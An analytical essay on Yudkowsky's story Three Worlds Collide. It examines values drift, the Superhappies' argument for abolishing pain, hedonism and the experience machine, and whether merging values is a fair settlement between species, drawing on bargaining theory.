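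Readers' practical questions show how much the story leaves out. They asked whether anyone in this society could say they were busy, what happened to celebrities, whether a stranger could stop you in a corridor on your way somewhere, and what would happen if a hundred people wanted the same person at once. A sceptic in the later thread proposed comparing the length of each friendly explanation with that of the line it explained, and distrusting any with a high "backpedal ratio". Although this test is crude, since some true things take a while to explain, he was right that an ingenious reader can make almost any remark harmless. The existence of a harmless reading is therefore little evidence that the story supports it.

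### Does the example show values drifting?

The simplest defence is that Yudkowsky wanted to show that human values could change beyond what a reader can accept, not to recommend anything. A change that readers found easy to accept would not have shown this. The defence is reasonable, but it still leaves him with an awkward choice about how much to explain.

One reader imagined that everyone might carry a small security robot that repels all attacks unless its owner has opted out. Legalising rape would then harm nobody who hadn't chosen the risk. Another reader told somebody with a similar idea that he was trying too hard to make the premise acceptable, because such a future would not be shocking. It also wouldn't involve any change in basic values, since people could care about consent as much as before and have found a better way to protect it. Without the robots, their values may well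 have changed, but readers have no reason to think the change is an improvement.

The same problem affects some real examples. A defender compared the reader to someone from the seventeenth century who learns that witchcraft and consensual sodomy will both be legal. But people stopped executing witches largely because they stopped believing in them, which C. S. Lewis argued in *Mere Christianity* was an advance in knowledge, not morals. Attitudes to gay sex are a much better example of changing values, although changes in factual and religious belief helped there too.

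Biotechnology might instead have altered people's feelings so that they no longer mind. In that case values really have drifted and perhaps nobody suffers, but the change looks much like what the Superhappies intend to do to humanity. One commenter thought the passage was meant to make readers find the legalisation abhorrent for the same reason that they should resist any further alteration. The passage supports the opposite conclusion equally well, because if the ancients were wrong to be horrified by their children, Akon may also be wrong to be horrified by the Lady 3rd.

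Under Yudkowsky's theory of "right", a change counts as progress if it follows from arguments that would persuade the people who held the old view, and as something like the murder pill if it merely replaced their values. The Confessor never mentions such an argument. He says that the ancients try not to be too shocked, which suggests that nobody has persuaded them. His deference to the young may be politically wise among immortals, but it doesn't show that the young are right.

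The scene therefore vividly shows two generations who can't understand each other and how alien our descendants might be. It is poor support for the claim that a better future would shock us, because Yudkowsky describes a shocking change but gives almost no reason to think it an improvement. A commenter on *Building Weirdtopia* had already sketched a more promising example, a society in which the government knows everything about everybody and everybody knows everything the government does. Yudkowsky could have extended this to private letters and thoughts. The ancients would have had good reason to consider a coup, since they would remember what secret police did with such knowledge. Men and women would have been about equally alarmed. The young would have had an answer that even the Confessor could feel, because in their world nobody could have beaten his brother almost to death while the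 police looked away.

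## What, if anything, is lost in a life without suffering?

The story's future humans gave up one of their ancestors' strongest moral rules but kept bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, the three things the Superhappies want them to give up. In *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part of the story, Akon argues for accepting the Superhappies' terms. He tells his officers that he has "gone entire hours without being in pain" and that on the whole it wasn't so bad, and none of them can say exactly what he has left out.

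### One chemistry for genes and thoughts

Humans pass on traits through DNA and think with electrical and chemical signals between neurons. The Superhappies use a single chemical system for both, so they can pass thoughts to a partner along with genes. The Xenopsychologist guesses that sex has been their only way of communicating since before they became intelligent. Their first message asks whether the humans would like to have sex, which to the Superhappies is the same as asking to talk. They communicate with other ships through a kind of remote sex, and Akon realises with dismay that one of them is probably making love to an avatar of him.

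They can share skills this way. Each of them may remember the work of all their greatest scientists, and the Xenopsychologist suspects that their Galileo lived only about thirty years ago. They also share feelings. When their first speaker learns that human genes and brains work separately, he weeps, because he concludes that there is no trace of love among the stars. The translator has no word for what he thinks humans lack and renders it as "untranslatable 2".

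Superhappies never state what they don't believe, which rules out fiction, modesty and much humour. They have also trained themselves not to withhold information. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that they are weak at modelling minds they can't have sex with. They show this at once when they take only seconds to compose a pornographic film for the humans that includes tentacles pushing a baby back into its mother. They include this because childbirth is their greatest pleasure and they like to prolong it.

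The Lady 3rd belongs to the kiritsugu, an order of emergency commanders whose ideas go back to early Superhappies who gave up happiness and suppressed their emotions to become perfectly skilled at helping others. These early Superhappies thought that something mattered more than feeling good, but the rest of the species forced them back to normal. The ship still depends on three officers who can put their feelings aside.

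### The Lady 3rd's case

The Lady 3rd addresses humankind as though it were one person. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans prefer the absence of pain to its presence, and the presence of pleasure to its absence.
2. The Superhappies had the same preferences, and when they could remove the causes of suffering, they did.
3. Humans also acquired technology, but they still allow suffering.
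4. The Superhappies share what others feel, so human suffering hurts them as well.
5. Human adults defend pain with complex theories, but their children have no such theories and only want the pain to stop.
6. Humans should therefore repair themselves.

If they won't, the Superhappies will answer any child who calls for help, even if it takes 65,536 ships.

The weak point is the move from the first step to the last. Nearly everyone would rather be without any particular pain if nothing else changed. That preference extends to all pain only if removing all of it would also change nothing else. A runner may wish away the ache in every mile and still refuse a lift to the finishing line. One reader of the third part thought Akon should have said that humans don't know how to remove pain without damaging other things they value. The reader added that the Lady 3rd ought to respect that answer,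 because she has left her own sympathetic pain in place for much the same reason. She could reply by offering to remove the pain herself, and the humans would then have to decide whether to trust her to do it when her people had just misunderstood childbirth.

The fourth step is also weaker than it seems. The Superhappies can't access human minds directly, so they have to match human experiences to their own as best they can. A species that has abolished pain may find even a small pain unbearable, so what the Superhappies feel on a child's behalf could be much worse than what the child feels. A commenter under *In Praise of Baby-Eating* accused them of overreacting for this reason, arguing that suffering is only as bad as it is for the person who suffers, however much it revolts an observer.

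### Sympathy that hurts

Akon replies that the Superhappies hurt when others hurt, so they too must think that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. He suggests that if they stopped feeling that pain, they would be less the sort of people they wanted to be.

The Lady 3rd says that he has confused two probabilities. If her people valued sympathetic pain, they would certainly feel it, but it doesn't follow that because they feel it they probably value it. Suppose, for illustration, that Akon begins by giving a 10% chance to the idea that they value it. Even if they don't, there might be an 80% chance that they would feel it anyway, because a faculty for sharing every feeling is simpler than one with an exception for pain. The chance that they value it, given that they feel it, is then

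(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. She adds that if they ever met a species they couldn't repair, they would stop themselves from sharing its pain and give themselves an urge to relieve it instead.

Something like this is possible for humans, since concern for others doesn't have to hurt. In a study published in 2014, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained volunteers to share the feelings of people in distressing films, which made the volunteers feel worse. When the same volunteers then trained in compassion, a warm concern for the sufferer, their positive feelings rose again.

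Feeling pain may help people notice when someone else needs concern. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked whether pain is "the price of empathy" by testing patients who had never been able to feel it. The patients recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else, but they tended to underestimate how much an injury hurt when they watched videos with neither a visible face nor an audible cry. A Superhappy with an urge to help in place of sympathy might similarly help a screaming child but overlook one who was suffering quietly.

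Akon could also have asked the Lady 3rd about grief, a version of his question that probability doesn't answer. Many people would not take a pill to avoid grieving for a friend, because they think sorrow is the right response to the death and feeling nothing would be a failure of love. The Lady 3rd would take the pill, provided she could still help whoever was left. Her answer might have shown Akon the difference in values he was looking for.

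### Children who have no philosophy of pain

Her point about children is her strongest, and Akon has already accepted its main premise. Minutes earlier he told her that humans couldn't leave the Babyeaters alone because the children "do not share that choice." Human children don't share the choice to keep pain either. Being digested alive is far worse than breaking a finger, which makes the Babyeater children's case more urgent but doesn't change the principle.

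Parents do override their children's protests, and a parent is right to vaccinate a screaming toddler who doesn't understand immunity. But the parent is right because the child needs the vaccine, and any decent parent would choose a painless one if the clinic had it. The comparison with parents therefore helps Akon only if children need the pain itself to grow up well. Even people who say hardship builds character don't break a child's finger for that purpose.

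Adults have been badly wrong about children's pain before. Well into the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a randomised trial in premature babies undergoing heart surgery. Those given a strong painkiller had much smaller stress responses and fewer complications afterwards. The Lady 3rd's complaint applies here, because the babies couldn't argue with the doctors' theory.

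A commenter in *Seq Rerun Three Worlds Decide*, part of LessWrong's 2013 rereading, thought that humans would move closer to the Superhappy view if they could feel their children's pain. The commenter had also considered mutilating himself on the ship's bridge to show the aliens that pain passes. That demonstration would have failed, because an adult who hurts himself to make a point has the kind of philosophy that a child lacks.

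Another reader, commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, made a better suggestion, that the Superhappies switch pain off by default and let each person switch it on. Children would not suffer for a philosophy they had never accepted, which almost completely answers the argument from children, and adults who valued pain could still have it. If hardly anyone ever used the switch, much of the old praise for suffering would look like a way of coping with what nobody could avoid. Some people surely would use it, since people already pay for very hot food and long-distance races, though they mostly choose pains they can stop.

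### Pills and experience machines

The best-known argument that pleasure isn't everything comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. We want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. We want to be people of a certain kind, and somebody in a tank is hardly brave or witty. We also want contact with a reality that other people haven't designed for us.

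Yudkowsky reached a similar view in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun than research that nobody would bother with the real thing. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. He wanted to be happy, but he thinks most choices have several aims. When he takes ibuprofen for a headache so that he can finish a blog post, for example, he values both the relief and the post. Anyone who claims that happiness is all we value would have to show that it is the only consequence we care about in every choice.

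He also doubted that truth or beauty had any worth with nobody there to enjoy it. He wouldn't value a screensaver that made lovely pictures forever in a locked room. The value of a discovery, he thought, requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He gives no formula, but multiplication captures the idea. If O measures what someone really achieves and S measures how good it feels, then

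value = O × S

A life in Nozick's tank might have S = 10 and O = 0, so its value is zero. A scientist who makes great discoveries and enjoys them moderately might have S = 5 and O = 10, for a value of 50. A Superhappy scientist who makes equally great discoveries in constant delight would have S = 10 and O = 10, for a value of 100. Yudkowsky's objection to the pill therefore gives no reason to reject the Superhappies, unless their discoveries or friendships are less real than ours.

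His Fun Theory posts address the question more fully. In "High Challenge" (December 2008) he pointed to computer games, whose players look for difficulty and soon tire of a game they can win without effort. "Free to Optimize" (January 2009) argues that people should shape their own lives rather than have a vastly stronger power keep intervening to improve them. In "Serious Stories", from the same month, he worried that a world where nothing can go badly wrong has no stories worth telling. He didn't want to keep pain as it is, however, and considered making the worst pains milder and pleasures stronger.

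"Free to Optimize" presents the strongest objection to the Lady 3rd's plan. Yudkowsky had already written in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that a hidden puppet master would lower the value of a future even if nobody in it ever found out. The Superhappies are not hidden, but if they remake humanity by force, even a wonderful result will be their achievement and not a human one. This is a reason not to impose a painless life, but it leaves open whether humans would lose anything by choosing one for themselves.

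### Archimedes satisfied

Hedonists think that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), suggest that much of the reluctance to plug into Nozick's machine is a preference for whatever life we already have. Felipe De Brigard had tested this by telling students that they were already in such a machine and asking if they wanted to leave. When he said that their real lives were in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he said that they were really rich artists in Monaco, only half wanted to leave.

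Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later compared Nozick's machine with pills. Fewer than a third of the people they asked would plug into the machine, but about half would take a pill that gave them similarly good experiences, and nearly nine in ten would take one that improved how well they functioned in the real world. People apparently object to the tank more than to the good feelings. The Superhappies don't put anyone in a tank, so their offer should appeal to many of the people who refuse Nozick's.

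All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* develops this into a case against the story. Its writer thinks Yudkowsky wanted readers to see the Superhappy future as wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly and forgetting everything else. In a 1965 experiment, hungry rats with electrodes in their brains went on pressing a lever for current when they could have had food, and some starved. The Superhappies are nothing like these rats. They have friends, make new things, and have crossed space to investigate a nova. Given John Stuart Mill's choice between Socrates dissatisfied and a contented pig, the writer can see why someone would choose Socrates, but finds that choice hard to defend against "Archimedes satisfied". (The rats may not even have been happy. As All The Tropes notes, wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain circuits.)

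Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on the seventh part that the premise of the Superhappies is that they are "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values. He added that some readers found themselves agreeing with them, and he wondered how that would turn out in real life. One reader had commented on the third part that the Superhappies were simply right, since they grow, learn and even seem willing to give up some happiness for more accurate beliefs.

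The Confessor understands the attraction of a life without pain better than anyone else on the ship. In *Interlude with the Confessor* he tells Akon how appealing it can sound "under certain circumstances", and that in a sense he once tried to take the Superhappy path himself, though he "wasn't a very competent neuroengineer". He is presumably talking about drugs.

### Pleasure all the way down

The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed something close to the Superhappy programme for the real world. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he argued that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. People would still have better and worse moments, but even the worst would be pleasant. He calls these variations gradients of bliss, and wants to keep them because a mind that felt the same whatever happened would have no reason to do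 anything. He compares this to lovemaking, where partners respond to rises and dips in pleasure although none of it hurts.

Pearce sometimes illustrates this with numbers. If ordinary feelings run from −10 to +10, a future person's might run from +70 to +100. One rule that would do this is

new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling

which turns −10 into 70 and +10 into 100. Everything stays in the same order, so someone who preferred Bach to a traffic jam would still prefer Bach. Decision theorists know that shifting and stretching a utility function in this way changes none of an agent's choices, even between gambles. A person could in principle go on caring about the same things in the same complicated proportions and never have a bad day. The catch is that feelings may not work like utilities. People might respond to how good they feel overall, and somebody at +70 might not bother to get up.

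*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay on how to stay blissful without going insane, proposes combining bliss with a systematic exploration of states of consciousness. It also treats the pitfalls of present methods as problems to solve before anyone tries this. Whether a mind could stay curious at a hedonic level of +70 depends largely on how brains work, and a few unusual people provide some evidence.

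### People who feel no pain

In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described three families from northern Pakistan in which some children had never felt pain. The researchers had heard of a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. The six people they examined had normal intelligence and could feel touch, warmth and pressure. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them as small children, and most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until they limped. Each had inherited two broken copies of a gene for a sodium channel, Nav1.7, which pain-sensing nerves need to fire.

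Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has had a much easier life. Doctors became curious about her in her mid-sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Earlier, she had hardly noticed the damage to her hip, even though it needed replacing. Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in 2019 that she lacks a stretch of DNA near a gene called FAAH and has a weaker version of the gene itself. The gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical related to pain and mood, so she has unusually high levels of it. She gave birth without pain, got the lowest possible score on an anxiety questionnaire, and says she rarely feels afraid. She also forgets words, mislays things, and sometimes discovers that she has burned herself when she smells the burn.

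Cameron has raised children, worked and kept her friends, so it is hard to argue that love or a worthwhile life requires much pain. But she is one person, and she lives among people who feel pain and have filled the world with guard rails and warnings to protect themselves. The mutation behind her good spirits may also cause her mild memory trouble.

The Pakistani children show what happens when the warning disappears along with the pain. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to provide the warning without the pain. His leprosy patients had lost feeling in their hands and feet and kept injuring them, so his team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that sounded a buzzer or flashed a light. In *The Gift of Pain*, written with Philip Yancey, he recalled that patients ignored these signals when they were busy. His team then switched to an electric shock, delivered to a part of the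 body that could still feel. Patients turned the device off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and out of the person's control.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who would replace pain with information, but less so for the Superhappies, who could build an irresistible reflex to pull away from a flame or make the drop in pleasure so steep that nobody would want to linger. A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* called pain and pleasure signals of the wrong and right path. He saw a point in improving the signal, though he thought the duty to minimise other people's pain was ridiculous. Humans don't yet know how to do this. A switch that adults control, like the one the other reader proposed, would also have to leave some protection in place when pain was turned off.

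Drugs meant to mimic these rare conditions have had mixed results. A Pfizer drug that blocked the FAAH enzyme raised anandamide as intended but did not relieve pain in arthritic knees. In 2016 another such drug killed one volunteer in a French trial and injured several more, probably because it affected other enzymes too. Drugs aimed at Nav1.7 have mostly disappointed, but in January 2025 American regulators approved suzetrigine, which blocks a related channel, for short-term pain.

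The Far Out Initiative wants to make Cameron's condition available to others and to breed farm animals that suffer less. It is named after FAAH-OUT, the stretch of DNA where her deletion lies. In 2024, when its work was still at an early stage, it won a grant from the blogger Scott Alexander's programme. Humans might accept the Lady 3rd's argument more readily when it is applied to farm animals, because a pig has no philosophy of pain either. A critic could answer that the pig would be better off outside the factory farm.

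### Heartbreak is harder to remove

Bodily pain is the easiest of the Superhappies' three targets to defend removing. Embarrassment can help people earn trust. In experiments published in 2012, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that people trusted someone more if he looked embarrassed by praise or by a mishap. One of Yudkowsky's readers worried that humans would behave worse without shame and guilt, so the Superhappies would have to remove human aggression too, and each repair would require another until the result was mostly Superhappy. This was a guess, since nobody has tried it. Cameron's case doesn't refute it, because although she is cheerful and seldom anxious, nobody has reported that she is shameless.

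Romantic troubles are a different problem because they involve two people. If Alice loves Bob and he doesn't love her, a painkiller might make her feel better, but she still won't have what she wants. To end the trouble, somebody has to change what one of them wants. In "Interpersonal Entanglement", posted less than two weeks before the Superhappies first appeared, Yudkowsky objected to giving everyone an artificial partner designed to please them. He thought it would make human life simpler and poorer, since much of what makes other people interesting is that they have wishes of their own.

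The Superhappies avoid the problem by sharing thoughts and feelings so fully that lovers presumably rarely misunderstand each other. They treat complexity as a concession. The Lady 3rd offers to seek pleasure "in more complex ways" as long as the total doesn't fall much. A Superhappy may be as curious as Archimedes and much happier, but All The Tropes' comparison with a satisfied Archimedes leaves out that a species without fiction, secrets or unanswered love has fewer kinds of relationship to be happy in.

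One commenter on the seventh part proposed removing humans' capacity to fall out of love, along with their preferences for monogamy and heterosexuality. This would prevent a great deal of misery, but if someone stayed with you for fifty years, you could no longer take it as a sign that they still wanted to.

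## Is merging values a fair settlement between species?

The Lady 3rd asks humans to give up pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, but under her plan any species that demands a change from another must change itself in return. Akon's first thought is that this might be the best procedure for any meeting between species.

Her method is value merging, in which each party adopts a compromise among all the parties' goals. An ordinary treaty restricts what people do without changing what they want, so somebody has to watch for cheating. Species that had merged their values would want much the same things and would have little reason to cheat. The drawback is that merging intrudes further into people's lives than any treaty does.

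### What each species would give and get

| | What it must change | What it gets | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Babyeaters** | Eat children only before they become sentient; lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two neighbouring species that also eat their young | No |
| **Humans** | Lose the same three things; bear extra infants and eat most of them before sentience | Superhappies with a sense of humour and art that humans enjoy; "untranslatable 2", which is supposed to deepen love | In name only |
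| **Superhappies** | Take pleasure in more complex ways; learn art and humour; bear extra infants and eat most of them | Neighbours who no longer suffer; sex with humans, using mechanical aids | Yes, since they wrote the terms |

The Superhappies have thought hardest about how the Babyeaters would change. They would alter the Babyeater life cycle so that children became sentient only after the age at which adults eat them. Before then, the children could still flee, scream and make simple spoken objections, so the hunt would look much as it always had.

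In return, humans and Superhappies would start eating infants too, though these infants would scream without being conscious. The Babyeaters had urged humans to eat their children, so this is one of the few concessions in the settlement that anyone had requested. But they presumably meant conscious children. They admire parents for overcoming their love of a child who knows what is happening, and a parent has much less to overcome if the child isn't conscious.

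The clause about eating infants is the most repellent to humans and possibly the least harmful. An infant that has never been sentient can't be afraid, and the people who ate it would by then want to. In the Normal Ending, Akon expects the survivors to regret the infants they didn't eat. A reader who still objects needs a reason other than suffering, perhaps the kind of people humans would become. The clause is also odd for the Superhappies. One reader of the fifth part pointed out that they don't distinguish between genes and thoughts, so they might regard a brain's growth as already a kind of thinking.

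The Lady 3rd tells the humans that the Babyeaters will probably refuse and that the Superhappies will then have to use force. She hopes humankind will be more reasonable. When the Lord Pilot says no, the Xenopsychologist tells Akon that she doesn't think refusal was an option. The Superhappies think perhaps fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and their ship grows by 2% an hour, so it can split in two every thirty-five hours.

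Akon nonetheless defends them. His own crew's best plan was to alter the Babyeater children, sterilise the adults and imprison those who wouldn't surrender. If prisons cost too much, humans would kill most of the prisoners and keep enough alive to preserve Babyeater culture. The plan offered the Babyeaters no compensation.

### Adding utilities or multiplying gains

The Lady 3rd wants to combine utility functions but doesn't say how. The simplest way is to add them up. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group and all its members choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. For Superhappies (S) and humans (H), leaving the Babyeaters aside for now, that is

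W = w<sub>S</sub>U<sub>S</sub> + w<sub>H</sub>U<sub>H</sub>

where the weights, w, say how much each party counts. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't say what the weights should be.

John Nash had proposed another method in 1950. He began with the disagreement point, d, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Each party's gain is whatever it gets above that, and the Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains:

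N = (U<sub>S</sub> − d<sub>S</sub>) × (U<sub>H</sub> − d<sub>H</sub>)

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, both parties have equal weight, and failure is worth 0 to each of them.

| | Superhappies | Humans | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Full conversion of humanity** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Compromise** | 7 | 6 | 13 | 42 |

Both methods favour the compromise. Multiplying all the Superhappies' numbers by ten changes the sums to 10 for no change, 100 for full conversion and 76 for the compromise, so adding now favours conversion. The product for the compromise rises to 420, but the other two products are still zero, so Nash's method still favours the compromise.

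Rescaling the Superhappies' utility function doesn't change what they want, because its unit is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats cooperation between agents with different values as a bargaining problem in which someone must choose a compromise. In a forum discussion, Treutlein pointed out that "just summing up" utility functions is underspecified until someone chooses a scale, and that the sum may also leave a party worse off than no deal would.

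Someone might reply that the larger numbers could be real. If a Superhappy's joys and sorrows are ten times as intense as a human's, perhaps they should count for ten times as much. Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that maximizing total utility means sacrificing everybody to it. *Humans are utility monsters*, a LessWrong post, argues that people already behave like this towards other animals, since nobody planning a hydroelectric dam adds up the losses to the squirrels in the valley. Humans who objected to the Superhappies' weighting would have to explain why their own was better. A commenter on the post gave one answer, asking why a large number in the monster's utility function should make any difference to his own.

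Nash's method avoids this dispute by ignoring intensity. If human pain hurt the Superhappies far more than losing it would hurt humans, the product wouldn't reflect the difference. *Gains from trade*, a post about bargaining between very unequal partners, makes a different objection, that a product of utilities "makes no intrinsic sense". It says the method has some good properties; for example, removing an option that nobody was going to choose never changes the result. But it argues that this matters only if the parties reached their disagreement point by a process with the same property, which it says is impossible.

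### When one side can win a war

The table assumed that failure was equally bad for everyone. In the story, the Superhappies can convert humanity by force, so suppose that failure means conquest, worth 9 to them and 1 to the humans. By accepting the compromise, the Superhappies would get 7 and lose 2. Full conversion by agreement would give the humans 0, which is worse than being conquered, and leaving humanity unchanged would cost the Superhappies 9. None of the three outcomes is better than war for both sides. (If failure meant that the two species simply parted, humans would keep their 10 and wouldn't need a deal.)

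They could still agree on a lottery. With a one-in-four chance of the compromise and a three-in-four chance of full conversion, the Superhappies expect 9.25 and the humans 1.5. Both do slightly better than in a war, and no other mixture of these outcomes gives a larger product of gains. But the humans expect 1.5 instead of 6 only because the Superhappies have a fleet.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) accepts this as an unwelcome fact about bargaining. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to remove the suffering in them. If an outright winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, each side expects 50 when their chances are equal. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so a compromise could be worth about 60 to each side.

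The compromise changes with the balance of power. When the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, Tomasik's version of the Nash solution gives them about 88 points and the welfarists about 34. That is more than the expected 20 the welfarists would get from fighting, though it is still a bad deal for them by most standards of fairness. If the stronger side's chance rises to 99%, the same formula still gives the weaker side about 6 points, and the stronger side gives up less than half a point. A weak party can gain a lot if the stronger one can grant its most important wishes while giving up little.

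The Superhappies seem to offer more than this. If their terms are worth 7 to them and 6 to the humans, they are giving up 2 points they could take by force. That fits Akon's impression that they would have proposed the same solution whichever side was stronger. A species that expects to meet others might have good reasons for such a policy, since it could one day be the weaker party.

Caspar Oesterheld gives another reason to merge values, which applies even to civilisations that never meet. He argues that if many civilisations reason alike, one that takes the others' values into account gets evidence that they are doing the same. He concludes that they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. The Lady 3rd reasons similarly about humans. When Akon says that he can't speak for all humankind, she replies that his choice is good evidence of what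 other human decision makers would choose.

It is harder to say whether the offer is worth 6 to humans. The Superhappies protect what they care about most by agreeing to seek more complex pleasures only "so long as the total amount of our pleasure does not significantly decrease". The humans get no similar right to refuse changes that would make them unrecognisable to themselves, and the Babyeaters get no protection for the sacrifice at the centre of their morality.

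The humans have few ways to push for better terms. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested a method for dealing with someone whose idea of fairness favours himself. If you think ten coins should be split evenly and the other person insists on keeping six, you accept with a probability just below five-sixths. His offer then earns him slightly less than five coins on average, so he would do better to offer an even split. This works only if your refusal leaves him worse off, and the Superhappies can take 9 by force whenever humans refuse an offer worth 7 to them.

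One reader suggested that the humans should threaten to hurt themselves, since the Superhappies feel other people's pain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how good the far future is likely to be, treats such threats as a serious danger to bargaining between groups with different values. A victim who gives in will usually still think the world is worse than if the threat had never been made, and if the victim refuses, the threatener may have to carry it out. The Superhappies' plan to convert humanity by force isn't quite a threat in this sense, because they would do it for its own sake even if it won them no concessions.

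*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses surrogate goals to defend AI agents against threats. An agent with a surrogate goal dislikes some harmless event as much as it dislikes the harm its owner fears. A blackmailer can then threaten the harmless event, and if the talks break down, nobody gets hurt. The Superhappies, who can redesign their own feelings, might learn to hate the sound of a cracked bell as much as a human scream, so that human blackmailers could threaten to crack bells instead of hurting people.

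### The party that said no

The Babyeaters rejected the settlement, and the Superhappies destroyed their ship. One reader thought the refusal showed that the offer was unfair, because fair-minded Babyeaters would never have proposed it had they been the stronger side. Another asked readers to imagine that powerful Babyeaters had made a one-sided offer to weak Superhappies and attacked them when they declined.

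In the second case, strong Babyeaters might have told the other species to start eating sentient children and, as compensation, offered to numb the children first. They could have called this a compromise too, since everyone would get part of what they wanted. In both cases, the stronger party decides which part of each morality is essential and which part it can trade away.

A third species makes things worse for the Babyeaters. As Tomasik notes, when there are more than two parties, a deal that each party prefers to fighting can still collapse because some of them do better by breaking away together. The humans and the Superhappies both want to save the children, and together they don't need the Babyeaters' consent. Just before the Superhappies attack, the Lady 3rd asks whether the humans are allied with the Babyeater ship. Akon says no without thinking, and the Confessor's shout comes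 too late to stop him from telling the Superhappies, the strongest party, that nobody will defend the Babyeaters, the weakest.

The best defence of the Superhappies is that the Babyeaters who refused the change were all adults, and they were refusing on behalf of the children they planned to eat. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes instructions for an AI to work out a moral answer by simulating a negotiation. The AI lists everyone involved, then the possible actions, and then considers what each person would agree to if consulted. Such a list for the Babyeaters would have to include the children. Those who are eaten far outnumber the adults, and nearly all of them would presumably vote for the change.

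That may justify overruling them, but it doesn't make the result an agreement. With the Babyeaters, the Superhappies are carrying out a rescue and compensating those they defeat. The compensation is still to their credit. In the Normal Ending, they arrive at Earth in crystal ships that Akon thinks a human or a Babyeater would find beautiful, so they have begun to change themselves even for a species that refused their terms.

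Tomasik discusses a partly similar human case, in which a farmer believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Opponents of slavery have nearly all the power, so any compromise would be more than 99% against slavery. They might give him a couple of extra shirts in return for letting them persuade him. Few people would think the farmer deserved more, and most would be uneasy about giving him even the shirts. The crew should presumably feel a similar unease about rewarding the Babyeaters, but nobody on the *Impossible* objects on those grounds.

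### Payment in the wrong currency

The humans object instead that they never asked for much of what they receive in return. One reader called the deal preposterously one-sided because Superhappy art and jokes are worth almost nothing to people who are about to lose their identity. Another thought the Superhappies had mistaken humans for "symmetrists" who care whether the other side changes as much as they do. This reader proposed that the Superhappies stay as they are, while humans give up only bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression, and receive untranslatable 2. Both sides might prefer these terms if acquiring a sense of humour is at all a burden to the Superhappies.

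In a sound bargain, each side concedes what it values least and the other side values most, as Tomasik's ecologists did when they gave up insects to keep the big animals. Forethought gives a simpler example. Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. The sacrifices don't have to be equal, and a concession that hurts the giver without helping the receiver is a waste.

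Some goods can satisfy two moralities at once. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, Forethought suggests the two groups might create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. The Superhappies' offer to take pleasure in more complex ways is a hybrid like this. For anyone who thinks human life matters for its variety, it is probably the most valuable part of their offer. But a hybrid isn't always available. For example, no single act of worship will satisfy two people who worship different gods, even though they may seem to have a lot in common.

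Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept if the other side concedes a sacred value in return. The exchange proposed to the Babyeaters fits this second pattern, because humans and Superhappies would violate something sacred of their own by eating infants. The Superhappies' offer to adopt jokes if humans give up their capacity for heartbreak is much closer to offering money.

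The Confessor expects the Superhappies to save the Babyeater children even if humanity does nothing, so the rescue is hard to count as part of what humans get in return for merging values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses goods that everyone values but that each person would rather let others fund. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy and would rather fill it with simulations of themselves, though all of them would be better off if everyone funded something they all valued. The rescue is this kind of good for the humans and the Superhappies. Humans could have offered to contribute, but the Superhappies don't need their labour or money.

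A better negotiating procedure might have helped. The Lady 3rd calls her terms a starting point for further negotiation and admits that she ought to hear the humans' ideas before giving hers, but Akon never makes a counter-offer. In *Compromise by “multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose that two parties take turns offering sets of options from which the other must choose. They prove that if both play well at every stage, they reach an efficient compromise between their preferences. Such a set would have let the humans choose between, say, keeping heartbreak and keeping embarrassment, and the Superhappies would have learned from that choice what mattered to humans. However, both parties must accept the procedure's rules, and it is designed for two parties, while the story has three.

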